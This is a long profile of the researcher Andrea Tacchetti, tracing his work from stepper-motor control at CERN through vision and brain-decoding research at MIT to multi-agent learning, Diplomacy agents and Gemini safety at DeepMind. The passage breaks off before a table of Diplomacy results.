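# Andrea Tacchetti: from vision research at MIT to multi-agent work at DeepMind

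## Career in outline: CERN, MIT, DeepMind

Andrea Tacchetti worked on equipment controls at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, before taking a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist. He joined DeepMind in 2017 and is now a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, where he works on the safety of Gemini, Google's family of large AI models.

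Tacchetti's doctoral research on vision examined how brains and machines recognise a face or an action when the viewpoint changes. At DeepMind he turned to groups of agents that compete, negotiate or share resources, and later to the behaviour of a single model in public use. It is hard to establish whether the earlier ideas carried over into the later work, partly because almost all of his papers have several authors and the author lists seldom show who did what.

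### Motors at CERN

Tacchetti belonged to the equipment controls and electronics section of CERN's Engineering Department. *Implementation and tuning of the Extended Kalman Filter for a sensorless drive* (Butcher, Masi et al., 2012), a conference paper from that department, addresses how to control a stepper motor, which turns in small fixed increments, through a long cable and without a position sensor. Tacchetti was the last of its four authors.

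CERN's Large Hadron Collider has collimators, movable jaws that close in on the particle beam and absorb stray particles. Stepper motors position them. The radiation there is so strong that the power electronics must be kept up to 1 km from the motors, as Masi, Conte and colleagues explained in *Driving the LHC Collimators’ Stepping Motors over 1 km with High Accuracy*. Over that distance, the cable distorts the signal from the driver to the motor. The radiation also rules out standard position sensors, and if a motor misses a step unnoticed, its collimator ends up in the wrong place.

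A Kalman filter gets round the missing sensor by estimation. At each instant it holds a best guess of quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the motor's position and speed. A model of the motor turns that guess into a prediction for the next instant, and the newest electrical measurement then corrects the prediction:

$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K_k\,\bigl(z_k - h(\hat{x}_k^-)\bigr)$$

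Here $\hat{x}_k^-$ is the prediction, $z_k$ is the measurement, $h(\hat{x}_k^-)$ is the measurement expected if the prediction were right, and $K_k$ is a gain that sets how much weight the mismatch gets. The "extended" filter handles a motor's nonlinear equations by treating them as linear over each short step. The gain is awkward to choose because it depends on how far to trust the model and how far to trust the measurements, which two covariance matrices express as numbers. Butcher and colleagues estimated these matrices and the motor's parameters from a single set of data from the real system. They also had to optimise the code so that the filter could run at the drive's sampling rate, and they reported that experiments confirmed both the tuning method and the implementation.

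### GURLS

That conference took place in September 2012, but Tacchetti may have left CERN earlier, since his first machine-learning paper went to a workshop in 2011. The paper was about GURLS (Grand Unified Regularized Least Squares), a software library for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to label new ones. *GURLS* (Tacchetti, Mallapragada and colleagues, 2013), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, contains the full description of the library's design and tests.

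The library rests on one old and simple method. Let $X$ hold $n$ examples with $d$ features each, and let $Y$ hold their labels, with one column per class. Regularised least squares looks for the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|XW - Y\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

where the second term penalises large weights and so discourages the model from fitting noise. Setting the derivative to zero leaves a system of linear equations, $(X^\top X + \lambda I)\,W = X^\top Y$, and computers are very good at those. The matrix on the left is $d \times d$; an equivalent "dual" form of the problem has an $n \times n$ matrix, so the user can pick whichever is smaller. One matrix serves all the classes at once, which keeps problems with many categories cheap. There is also a closed formula for the leave-one-out error, meaning the error on each example when the model learns from all the others, so choosing $\lambda$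 does not require training the model $n$ times over. For large data sets the library keeps the data on disk and loads it in pieces. Only the smaller of the two square matrices has to fit in memory, which by the authors' estimate allowed about 25,000 features on a machine with 8 gigabytes.

How much time this saved depended on the task. On a set of 3,800 examples of handwritten digits, the linear version of GURLS reached 92.3% accuracy in 0.49 seconds, while LS-SVM, a competing toolbox without the $d \times d$ form, needed 7,190 seconds for the same accuracy. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries between classes, both reached 98.3%, GURLS in 13,500 seconds and LS-SVM in 26,100. On a set of satellite images, the Gaussian version of GURLS was slower than LS-SVM, taking 20,796 seconds against 18,430, although it tried 400 parameter settings and LS-SVM at most 70. Tacchetti and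 colleagues' conclusion that all their Matlab versions were faster than LS-SVM therefore does not quite match their figures. The largest test set had only 10,000 examples, so the experiments hardly measured the half of the library meant for large data.

### MIT and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines

The journal paper lists Tacchetti's main affiliation as MIT's Center for Biological and Computational Learning, and his second as a laboratory that MIT shared with the Italian Institute of Technology. According to the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), it grew directly out of the first centre. Poggio headed CBMM, where Tacchetti did most of his doctoral work.

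The US National Science Foundation announced the centre in September 2013 with an initial $25 million over five years, as reported in MIT News' *Artificial-intelligence research revives its old ambitions*. Poggio complained at the time that machine learning had produced impressive special-purpose systems without explaining how the brain gives rise to intelligence. The centre was to work on both questions together. CBMM's *Our Vision* gives the goal as "a computationally based understanding of human intelligence", from which an engineering practice would follow. Half of the 20 founding faculty came from MIT and five from Harvard, and students were to have joint advisers, preferably from different fields. The research themes were circuits for intelligence, the development of intelligence in children, social intelligence, and the integration of vision, language and motor skills. The funding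 ended on 31 August 2025, according to MIT Quest, a sister programme with many of the same researchers, though the centre's summer course continues.

Patrick Winston, the centre's research coordinator, gave MIT News an example that helps explain what Tacchetti worked on there. When people see a picture of a man with a glass at his lips, they call it drinking. If the glass is a few inches further forward, they call it toasting. But they also call it drinking when a cat turns up its head to catch drops from a tap, "because it's the same story, not because it looks the same".

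A representation is the internal code into which a brain or a network turns an input such as an image. The raw brightness of each point in the picture is one such code, but it works badly for recognising actions because it puts the two pictures of the man close together and the cat far from both. A better code would group the man drinking with the cat drinking and separate them from the man making a toast. Tacchetti (2017) argued in *Learning invariant representations of actions and faces* that the need to recognise things across changes of appearance explains which codes the human visual cortex computes.

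Tacchetti's own publication list dates that thesis to 2018, but MIT's repository, the better authority, gives 2017 both as the date of issue and in the formal description of the degree. Separate evidence supports 2017 as the year he moved to DeepMind. *Visual Interaction Networks* (Watters, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in June of that year, lists DeepMind London as the affiliation of all six authors, with a Google e-mail address for each. An intern could have such an address, but Tacchetti also gives 2017 as the year he joined.

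Poggio's group had old ties to DeepMind. DeepMind and Google, then separate firms, were both industrial partners of the centre when it launched in 2013. CBMM's profile *Tomaso Poggio* lists Tacchetti among the past graduate students and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, among the former doctoral students and postdocs. It also names DeepMind as one of the companies that Poggio helped to start or invested in. These ties don't show how Tacchetti got the job, but he was not the first to go from Poggio's group to DeepMind.

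### From images to agents

The 2017 paper falls between Tacchetti's vision research and his multi-agent work. Watters and colleagues built a network that takes six frames of video, turns each scene into a list of codes, one per object, and predicts how the objects will move by computing how each pair interacts. The earlier question of which code to use remains, but the code must now support prediction as well as recognition. Much of Tacchetti's later work studied interactions between decision-makers instead of physical objects such as bouncing balls.

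That work draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The system isn't shown the right action, but receives a score after it acts and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. This is hard even with one learner in a fixed environment. It is harder in a multi-agent system, where several decision-makers act at once and affect one another's results. If the others are learning too, the reward for the same choice may change as their behavior changes.

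Self-interest adds a further difficulty. Each crew in a fishery gains by catching more, but all of them lose if the stock collapses. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help human or artificial agents reach jointly better outcomes in such situations. By 2022 Tacchetti was a Senior Research Scientist whose stated subjects were multi-agent systems and mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. He had by then co-written papers on the board game Diplomacy and on Democratic AI, a method that uses reinforcement learning to design a redistribution rule intended to win human players' votes.

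### Gemini safety

Tacchetti now describes his work simply as safety for Gemini. The fullest account of what the Gemini Safety team does is a March 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, in which Google DeepMind calls the team "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior" of the latest Gemini models. The team's methods are used in the Gemini app, Google's search engine and the service through which other companies use the models.

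Most of the duties in the advertisement concern post-training, which shapes how a language model responds to people after it has learned to predict text from a very large collection. The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first Gemini models, describes the usual sequence. Developers collect prompts that resemble real use, write examples of good answers, and train the model on those. They then gather people's judgements of alternative answers, train a second model to predict the judgements, and use its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The safety team applies such methods to text, images, video and audio. It also designs tests for gaps in the models' behaviour and works to make them robust against users who try to defeat the safeguards, giving priority to the most dangerous kinds of abuse.

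Three months later, Google DeepMind described where it thought this fell short in a second advertisement, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026). It argued that output filters, training to refuse and policy guardrails were built for single exchanges and "are not enough for agents that plan, act, and adapt". An agent that writes and runs code over many steps can presumably do harm through a series of actions that each look innocent. The company therefore wants training methods that make safety a property of the model itself, and it expects the team to work with its AGI Safety group to bring alignment research into practical training. Advertisements are evidence of what a team is meant to do, but they don't show how well it does it.

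Much less is public about Tacchetti's own part. The 2023 Gemini report lists him among several hundred "Core Contributors", a label for people with "significant impact throughout the project". The names are in random order, and the report doesn't say what he worked on. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) includes a long section on safety, covering training, automated attacks on the model and tests for dangerous capabilities, but his name appears only in the general list of contributors, without a role. Connecting him with any particular part of either report would be a guess.

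The same goes for Gemma, a family of smaller models that Google released in 2024 with downloadable weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) lists Tacchetti as a contributor, but not as one of the twelve core contributors, and acknowledges the Gemini Safety team separately. Open weights make safety harder in one respect, because a company can filter what goes in and out of a model on its own servers but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The Gemma developers relied on filtering the training data, on benchmarks and on internal attempts to provoke bad behaviour. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where lower is better, the larger version of Gemma 1.1 scored 38.75, against 61.77 for a comparable model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's model did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods,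 by 48.54 to 45.34.

Tacchetti continued to publish multi-agent papers after the Gemini work began. The bibliographic database entry *Andrea Tacchetti* lists five papers on games, teams or cooperation under 2024, alongside the Gemma report. Publication dates lag behind the research, sometimes by years. For example, Tacchetti and his co-authors had already presented one of the five, on teamwork in reinforcement learning, at a workshop in 2022.

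## Recognising things despite changes in appearance: the MIT research

A representation is invariant to a change if it stays the same when the input changes in that way. For example, a representation of a face is invariant to shifts if it is the same wherever the face appears in the image. Invariance alone is easy to achieve but useless, since a representation that turns every image into the number 7 is invariant to everything. A useful representation must also be selective, which means it differs when images show different things. The two requirements conflict, because discarding an object's position can easily discard some of what distinguishes it from other objects. At MIT, Tacchetti studied how a machine could meet both requirements and whether the human brain does.

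### Pooling over stored templates

Six researchers at MIT and the Italian Institute of Technology developed the theory, with Tacchetti listed as fifth author. *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2013) proposes that a visual system stores some images, called templates, along with transformed versions of each. The system compares a new image with every version by taking their dot product, which multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products. It then pools the results, combining them in a way that ignores their order.

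Write $I$ for the image, $t$ for the template and $g$ for a transformation such as a shift by one pixel. Shifting both pictures by the same amount leaves their dot product alone, since the same pairs of pixels still meet. Undoing $g$ on both sides therefore gives

$$\langle gI, t\rangle = \langle g^{-1}gI,\; g^{-1}t\rangle = \langle I,\; g^{-1}t\rangle$$

Moving the image to the right has the same effect on their comparison as moving the template to the left. Suppose the system has stored every shift of the template, and the image moves by a shift $h$. Each comparison $\langle hI, gt\rangle$ equals $\langle I, h^{-1}gt\rangle$, which compares the unmoved image with another stored version of the template. The results are the same numbers as before in a different order, so their average, largest value and histogram stay the same.

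A line of four pixels is enough to try this out, if a pixel shifted off the right end reappears on the left. Each row below gives the dot products of one image with the four shifts of one template.

| Template | Image | Values | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0) | (3,1,0,0) | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (1,0,0,0) | (0,3,1,0) | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (1,0,0,0) | (3,0,1,0) | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
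| (1,1,0,0) | (3,1,0,0) | 4, 1, 0, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| (1,1,0,0) | (0,3,1,0) | 3, 4, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (1,1,0,0) | (3,0,1,0) | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |

The image (0,3,1,0) is a shift of (3,1,0,0), and the two produce the same set of values with either template. But with the template (1,0,0,0), a different image, (3,0,1,0), also produces that set. The template (1,1,0,0) separates (3,1,0,0) from (3,0,1,0) because it adds neighbouring pixels, giving {4,1,0,3} for the first and {3,1,1,3} for the second. The choice of pooling also matters. With circular shifts, the average depends only on total brightness, so it is 2 for both images, but the largest value is 4 for the first and 3 for the second.

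Anselmi and colleagues showed that a system that keeps the whole histogram for each template can separate any finite number of images, up to a chosen precision, if it has enough templates. The number of templates needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. A later paper, *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015), derives invariance fairly directly from the properties of the group of transformations, but uses a separate argument from probability to prove selectivity.

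The templates can be unrelated to the new object, so a system that has stored how some images shift can produce an invariant code for an object it has seen only once. Neurons could plausibly do the calculations. The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described "simple" cells in the visual cortex, each tuned to a pattern in one place, and "complex" cells that combine their outputs. In the theory, a simple cell stores one version of a template in the strengths of its connections, and a complex cell pools the simple cells' outputs.

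An invariant representation should let a system learn from fewer labelled examples. Anselmi and colleagues conjectured that much of the difficulty of recognition comes from changes in position, size, lighting and viewpoint, and they proved a version of this for changes in position. If an object of $p \times p$ pixels can appear anywhere in a window $r$ times as wide and as high, a linear classifier using raw pixels needs on the order of $r^2p^2$ examples. With an invariant representation it needs on the order of $p^2$, a 25-fold reduction when the window is five times as wide and as high as the object. They also found that a simple classifier could tell computer-drawn cars from aeroplanes well after training on one example of each, provided all the images had the same position, size, lighting and viewpoint. But the researchers had aligned the images themselves, so the experiment measured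 the benefit of invariance without testing whether pooling could produce it.

Exact invariance requires strong assumptions. The system must have stored every transformed version of its templates and must normalise the images before comparing them. The transformations must also form a compact group, which means that each can be undone, any two in succession make a third, and the whole range is bounded. Rotations of a flat picture meet these conditions. Shifts and changes of size have no natural limit, so a module that covers only part of their range is invariant only under further conditions. Turning a head is harder still to handle, because it brings one ear into view and hides the other, and rearranging the first picture's pixels can't produce the newly visible ear. In such cases the theory offers only approximate invariance, and only if the templates resemble the new object, as other faces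 resemble a new face. Anselmi and colleagues suggested that this may be why primate brains have areas specialised for faces and bodies. They also acknowledged that a network which passes signals only forwards can't fully cope with cluttered scenes.

### Learning which images belong together

Before a system can pool over views of a face, it must identify which views belong to the same face. Anselmi and colleagues proposed grouping views by when they appear. Objects rarely turn into other objects from one moment to the next, so images in quick succession probably show the same thing. Cells that fire close together in time could wire together on that basis, without anyone labelling the images.

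Tacchetti, Voinea and Evangelopoulos (2017), in *Discriminate-and-Rectify Encoders*, turned the idea into a way of training neural networks, with Tacchetti and Stephen Voinea as equal contributors. Their network learned from sets of images called orbits. All the images in an orbit show one thing under different transformations, but the network never learns what the thing is. It adjusts its code $\Phi$ to reduce a weighted sum of two penalties:

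$$\Bigl|\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_p)\|^2+\alpha-\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_q)\|^2\Bigr|_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|x_c-\tilde\Phi(\Phi(x))\|^2$$

Here $x_p$ comes from the same orbit as the image $x$, and $x_q$ from another. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so the left-hand penalty vanishes once $x_q$ is farther from $x$ than $x_p$ is, by at least the margin $\alpha$. This encourages invariance within an orbit and selectivity between orbits. The other penalty trains a decoder, $\tilde\Phi$, to reconstruct the orbit's standard view $x_c$, such as an upright digit, from the code of any transformed version.

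One test used 50,000 handwritten digits, with 32 randomly rotated, sheared, resized and shifted copies of each. After training, a classifier had to name new transformed digits from just ten labelled examples, one per digit. It got 66% right, against 45% for an established method that was also trained without digit labels. Combining the two penalties helped here, since the left-hand penalty alone gave 35% and the decoder penalty alone 49%. A network trained with the digit labels did better than all of these methods.

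The results for faces were less clear. The data set had photographs of 129 people from 13 angles, and each orbit held the 13 views of one person under the same lighting. On a test of whether two photographs showed the same face, where 1 is a perfect score, the full method scored 0.94 and the left-hand penalty alone scored 0.93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test photographs came from a session not used in training, but they showed the same 129 people, so the experiment did not test whether the code worked for people it had not been trained on.

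An orbit can also be a stretch of video. In *Trading robust representations for sample complexity through self-supervised visual experience*, a 2018 conference paper, Tacchetti, Voinea and Evangelopoulos found that codes learned from unlabelled image sets and video reduced the number of labelled examples needed for several recognition tasks. Tacchetti went further in the thesis and called continuity in time "sufficient" for learning such representations. That is a reasonable claim about what an algorithm can do, but it is unclear whether brains learn this way. These networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how each connection contributed to the final error, and neuroscientists have not settled whether the visual cortex could do anything similar.

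### Reading actions from brain recordings

In a paper on which they were equal first authors, Tacchetti and Leyla Isik studied the brain directly, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head with millisecond timing. They filmed five actors from five angles as each ran, walked, jumped, ate and drank on a treadmill. The actors held an apple and a water bottle throughout, so that the bottle alone wouldn't identify drinking, and the researchers turned the treadmill instead of the camera to keep the background the same. They cut the film into 3,250 two-second clips. The main MEG experiment used 50 clips, one for each combination of actor, action and view (front or side), and each volunteer saw every clip 20 times.

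The analysis uses decoding, in which a classifier learns which pattern across the scanner's 306 sensors goes with each action and is then tested on recordings it was not trained on. Repeating this every 10 milliseconds shows when information about the action appears. If a classifier trained only on front views also succeeds on side views, the recordings must contain something that the two views share.

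*Fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system* (Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio, 2016) reports that less than 200 milliseconds into a video, after about six frames, a classifier could identify the action from eight volunteers' recordings with accuracy significantly above the 20% expected from guessing. This held both within a view and across views. CBMM's project page, *Invariant representations for action recognition in the human visual system*, gives the same time but five frames. The researchers were studying timing and did not try to maximise the classifier's accuracy. The volunteers themselves named 92% of the actions correctly when asked.

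The revised paper, *A fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system*, reported slightly different times, using ten volunteers in each experiment and a different test for when decoding begins. The signal appeared at 250 milliseconds within a view and 230 across views, with each time marking the middle of a 100-millisecond stretch of recording. With 10-millisecond stretches, the times were 210 and 250 respectively, so "around 200 milliseconds" is safer than "under 200".

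Isik and colleagues cared more about the gap between the two conditions than about the speed. Earlier studies had found that the brain tells still objects apart some tens of milliseconds before it becomes tolerant of changes in their size and position. The team found no significant gap for actions, and concluded that the brain recognises an action and builds invariance to viewpoint at the same stage. With ten people, though, failing to find a gap is weak evidence that there is none. The 95% confidence interval for the within-view time ran from 210 to 330 milliseconds, wide enough to hide a short delay. The researchers also made their wording more careful, from results that "show no difference" in the revised draft to a statement in the published abstract that they "were unable to detect a difference" (Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio, 2017).

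Two further experiments show that the method can detect a large delay. In one, volunteers watched moving dots that marked the actor's head, torso and joints, which removes most of the body's shape. Decoding began at 210 milliseconds within a view but not until 300 across views, a significant difference. In the other, they saw single still frames, and decoding was late and unreliable in both conditions. Fast recognition across viewpoints therefore seems to need both shape and motion. Eye movements are unlikely to explain the early signal, since they did not differ between actions until after 600 milliseconds. The method's precision was limited, as the classifier did no better than chance when it had to distinguish only between eating and drinking.

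### Do better models match the brain better?

These recordings show when the brain has a code for actions that stays stable when the view changes, but not why it has that code rather than another. Tacchetti's answer, as in the thesis, was the need for invariant recognition. If so, among similar networks, those that recognise actions better across viewpoints should also have internal codes more like the brain's.

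Tacchetti and his two co-authors on the MEG work compared four networks, each with two rounds of template matching and pooling. Three used the same fixed templates and differed only in the last pooling step. The first pooled over positions in the picture, the second also pooled over random groups of templates, and the third, following the theory, grouped templates that showed the same actor doing the same action from different angles. The fourth learned its templates by training on labelled actions.

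Isik and colleagues had already tested the grouping in their 2016 paper. On the same view, grouping by viewpoint gave 82% accuracy and random grouping 79%. Across views the figures were 49% and 36%, so the grouping mattered mostly when the network had to recognise things despite a change of view. In the four-way comparison, the network with learned templates was best across views, followed by the one with grouping by viewpoint.

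The researchers compared each network with the brain by looking at how differently it represented pairs of video clips, rather than by matching its units to brain areas. They measured how different the two clips were in the network's code for each of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 clips, did the same with the averaged MEG recordings of eight volunteers, and correlated the two sets of differences. They scaled the results so that 0 is the agreement expected from scrambled brain data and 1 is the best agreement between one volunteer and the average of the others. The networks ranked as the hypothesis predicted. The network with learned templates matched the brain data best, and the one that grouped templates by viewpoint beat both of the other fixed-template networks, with differences significant at the 5% level.

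The comparison between random grouping and grouping by viewpoint is the most informative, because those two networks had identical templates and differed only in their wiring. The network with learned templates differed from the rest in several ways, including the size of its filters and its training on action labels, so its better match could have more than one cause. The researchers also tested an artificial code that contained only the action category. It matched the brain less well than the two best networks, which suggests that sorting clips by action does not fully explain their match.

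In his thesis, Tacchetti called invariant discrimination "the computational principle" behind the brain's codes, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. All four networks belonged to one family, and none was trained for a different goal, such as predicting the next frame or working out what the actor wants. A network trained for one of those goals might match the brain equally well, in which case the correlation would not be evidence for recognition over prediction. A correlation between how well networks perform and how closely they match the brain also cannot show what shaped the brain during evolution or childhood. The brain data came from around 470 milliseconds, when decoding worked best, and by then signals are probably also flowing back from later areas to earlier ones. The four networks had no such feedback. A network with recurrent connections did no better, but the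 clips were short and simple, so feedback may not have been much help.

*Decoding the physics of observed actions in the human brain* (2025) examines invariance to far more than a change of camera angle, and is closer to Winston's example of the man and the cat who both drink. Volunteers in a brain scanner watched videos of actions such as breaking a stick or squashing a bottle, and also abstract animations of the corresponding interactions. The researchers trained a classifier on brain activity from the videos and tested it on activity from the animations, and vice versa, to isolate what the two share, which is the structure of the action's effect. A code for what an action does to an object could be as useful for prediction or planning as for recognition.

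*Dynamic spatiotemporal features in action recognition* (2026) opens with the question of how far brain representations of action reflect action recognition, which the thesis had treated as largely answered. It considers features such as the shape of the body part and the object, their positions, their relative motion and the order of events. The brain might track each of these for purposes other than recognising actions, and a network good at recognising actions would probably pick up many of them too.

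## Predicting other agents and playing Diplomacy

The 2017 network for predicting how objects move already had most of the components that Tacchetti later applied to agents. Watters and colleagues built the network, which updates an object's code by adding up the effects of all the other objects and combining the sum with the object's own motion. A decoder then turns the codes into positions and velocities. Because the predicted codes have the same form as those computed from the video, the network can use its own output as input and predict many steps ahead.

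The training videos showed three or six simulated balls in front of photographs, under five kinds of physics, including springs, gravity and billiards. On the three-ball scenes, the network's average error after 50 predicted steps was at most 7.5% of the frame's width. In one test the researchers made a ball invisible, and the network located it to within 4% of the frame's width over the first eight steps, using only its effect on the other balls. Removing the part of the network that computes effects between pairs of balls worsened predictions on every system except the one in which the balls drift without interacting. Training required the balls' true positions and velocities, which a simulator can supply but which don't come with ordinary video.

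### How a graph network computes

Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, turned this kind of pairwise calculation into a general design. Tacchetti was one of the paper's 27 authors. A graph network computes on entities and the links between them. One example in the paper is a set of rubber balls, some of them joined by springs. Each ball is an entity with a position, velocity and mass, each spring is a link with a stiffness, and gravity belongs to the scene as a whole. The network updates these in order:

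$$e'_k=\phi^e(e_k,\,v_{r_k},\,v_{s_k},\,u)\qquad v'_i=\phi^v(\bar e'_i,\,v_i,\,u)\qquad u'=\phi^u(\bar e',\,\bar v',\,u)$$

The network first updates each link $k$ with the function $\phi^e$, which takes the link's own properties, the entities at its two ends (the receiver $v_{r_k}$ and the sender $v_{s_k}$) and the global properties $u$. For the balls, $\phi^e$ might compute the force a spring exerts. The network then adds up the results for all the links arriving at entity $i$ to get $\bar e'_i$, the total force on that ball. The function $\phi^v$ uses this total to update the ball's position and velocity. Finally, $\phi^u$ updates the global properties from the pooled links and entities, and might compute the total energy. Each $\phi$ is usually a small neural network that learns its function from data.

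The network applies the same $\phi^e$ to every link and the same $\phi^v$ to every entity, so once trained it can run on a scene with more balls or different springs. The sums also make the result invariant to the order in which the entities are listed, much as pooling over templates gave invariance to shifts. A network that reads its input as a fixed list may give different results for different orders, and six objects can be listed in 720 ways. However, leaving out a link amounts to assuming that two entities do not affect each other directly, and a wrong assumption can make the predictions worse.

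### Predicting what agents will do

Unlike a ball's, an agent's next move depends partly on its goal, which an observer can't see. In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (2018), Tacchetti and colleagues tested whether a graph network could still predict agents' moves. Tacchetti, Francis Song and Pedro Mediano were equal first authors. The others included Thore Graepel, the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and Peter Battaglia, who had also worked on the two earlier papers.

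They used three small games on a grid, played by agents that had already learned through reinforcement learning:

| Game | Players and length | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | 2 players, 20 steps | Both players score 1 whenever they cover both target tiles |
| Coin Game | 2 players, 10 steps | Coins of two colours are good and of one colour bad, and each player knows only one of the good colours |
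| Stag Hunt | 2 or 4 players, 32 steps | An apple brings 5 to a single player, a stag brings 10 but takes two players to capture |

The model, called a Relational Forward Model, chains three graph networks. The middle one has a memory, so it can track how relations have developed during the game. Every apple, stag, coin or tile has a link to every agent, and the agents have links to each other. The links start empty, so the network has computed whatever they hold after the update. The researchers call this content a message.

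They trained the model on 500,000 recorded episodes and kept another 2,500 for testing and analysis. They scored it by the average number of steps for which it predicted every agent's action without error. Two of the baselines, NRI and VAIN, were existing relational networks. NRI infers which entities are linked, and VAIN reduces each link to a single attention weight. The other baselines were a version of the model without memory, a version without links between different entities, and an ordinary recurrent network that read the scene as one long list.

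All the models did about equally well on Cooperative Navigation. The new model beat NRI by a wide margin on the other two games and did better than VAIN throughout. The two baselines without relations came last. NRI differs from the new model only because it has to infer the links, so Tacchetti and colleagues suggested that inferring them works badly when a relation becomes important only partway through a game, as when a stag reappears.

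The researchers also used the messages to study the agents. Each message is a list of numbers, and its overall size, the Euclidean norm, tracked how much the sender influenced the receiver. The apple or stag with the largest message to an agent best predicted where that agent would move next. The message from a stag grew when the stag became available and shrank after its capture. Messages between the two players also grew when a stag appeared, but not significantly when an apple did, which one player can take alone. The players' messages to each other were larger when apples were scarce, though the correlation of −0.39 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The training doesn't force larger messages to mean stronger influence, so anyone using the method on a new game would have to check this again.

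The size of the influence does not show whether it is good or bad. To find out, the team trained a version of the model to predict each agent's return, the total reward it would collect by the end of the episode, and ran it with and without the link between the two players. If the model predicts 30 points for a player with the link and 26 without it, the teammate is helping. If the figures are reversed, the teammate is getting in the way. Half of the training examples lacked the link, so that the model would learn to make predictions without it. The teammate's estimated help was greatest around the capture of a stag, as one would expect. Removing the link hides the teammate's position from the model but does not remove the teammate from the game, so a teammate counts as helpful only if it does better than usual.

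In the last experiment, each learning agent had its own forward model, which trained alongside it. The agent received the model's predictions as an extra image showing where the other players would probably be at the next step. In Stag Hunt, agents with the model scored above 25 after about 600,000 training steps, while agents without it needed about a million. With four players, the figures were 500,000 and a million.

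The researchers concluded that such agents learn to coordinate with one another faster, but each game had only one learner, whose teammates were experts that had finished training. Two learners that keep changing their behaviour would be harder to predict. The researchers also pointed out that the forward model had no extra information, since every player could see the whole board. But it received that information as a list of objects and positions, while the other agents had to work from an image, which may explain part of the advantage. The games were also tiny, with a 6 × 6 grid for Cooperative Navigation and an 8 × 8 grid for the Coin Game.

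### Diplomacy without talking

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by owning more than half of them. Players write orders for their units in secret, and then all the units move at once. All units are equally strong, so attackers need support. Suppose France orders its unit in Paris into Burgundy and Germany orders its unit in Munich there too. Neither gets in. If the French unit in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France takes Burgundy by two to one, and Germany needs Italy's help to stop it. If Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, it cuts off the French support, and again neither France nor Germany gets into Burgundy.

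Tacchetti worked on Diplomacy with a fairly stable group at DeepMind. Yoram Bachrach and Ian Gemp co-wrote both Diplomacy papers and a paper on reward sharing with him. Tom Eccles, János Kramár and Graepel also co-wrote both Diplomacy papers. Gemp had completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2018, and Graepel also held a chair in machine learning at University College London. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) summarises the work of DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team and lists Bachrach and Tacchetti among its authors. Bachrach and Graepel also helped organise the first Cooperative AI workshop in December 2020.

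The group began with "No Press" Diplomacy, in which players can't communicate. Earlier successes in Go and two-player poker had relied on one player's gain being the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does, and it doesn't matter if the two players follow different equilibria. Neither of these is true of games in general. Two drivers who meet on a road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if each follows a different equilibrium. Diplomacy also has seven players, so several opponents can combine against a strategy that would have worked against any one of them.

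A turn in Diplomacy also allows between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ combinations of orders, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess. The best program until then, DipNet, had learned by imitating about 150,000 human games, and its developers had found that ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it.

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, also started from a network that imitates people and then improved it in rounds. A best response is the strategy that does best against given opponents. Finding it exactly is hopeless in Diplomacy, so the program samples. It draws a number of candidate orders $c_j$ from one network, and $B$ sets of orders $b_k$ for the other six players from the same or an earlier network. It tries each candidate against the same $B$ sets and averages the results:

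$$\hat Q(c_j)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} v\bigl(T(s,(c_j,b_k))\bigr)$$

Here $T$ applies the rules to the position $s$ and gives the next position, and $v$ is a network's estimate of the player's chances from there. The program plays the candidate with the highest average. After many such games, a new network learns to imitate the program's choices and predict who won, and the next round starts from that network.

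Always replying to the newest opponents could make the program go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers therefore compared this approach, iterated best response (IBR), with two forms of "fictitious play", which replies to the average of all earlier versions. One form (FPPI-1) trains a network to imitate that average. The other (FPPI-2) keeps the old networks and draws opponents from them, so it can use its newest networks to choose and evaluate its own moves. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy in fictitious play approaches a Nash equilibrium. For games with many players, Anthony and colleagues could prove only that an idealised version reaches a weaker kind of equilibrium.

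The table gives the average score of one agent against six agents of another type. A win counts as 1 point, and the survivors share the point if the game runs out of time. Each of seven equal players would average 14.3%.

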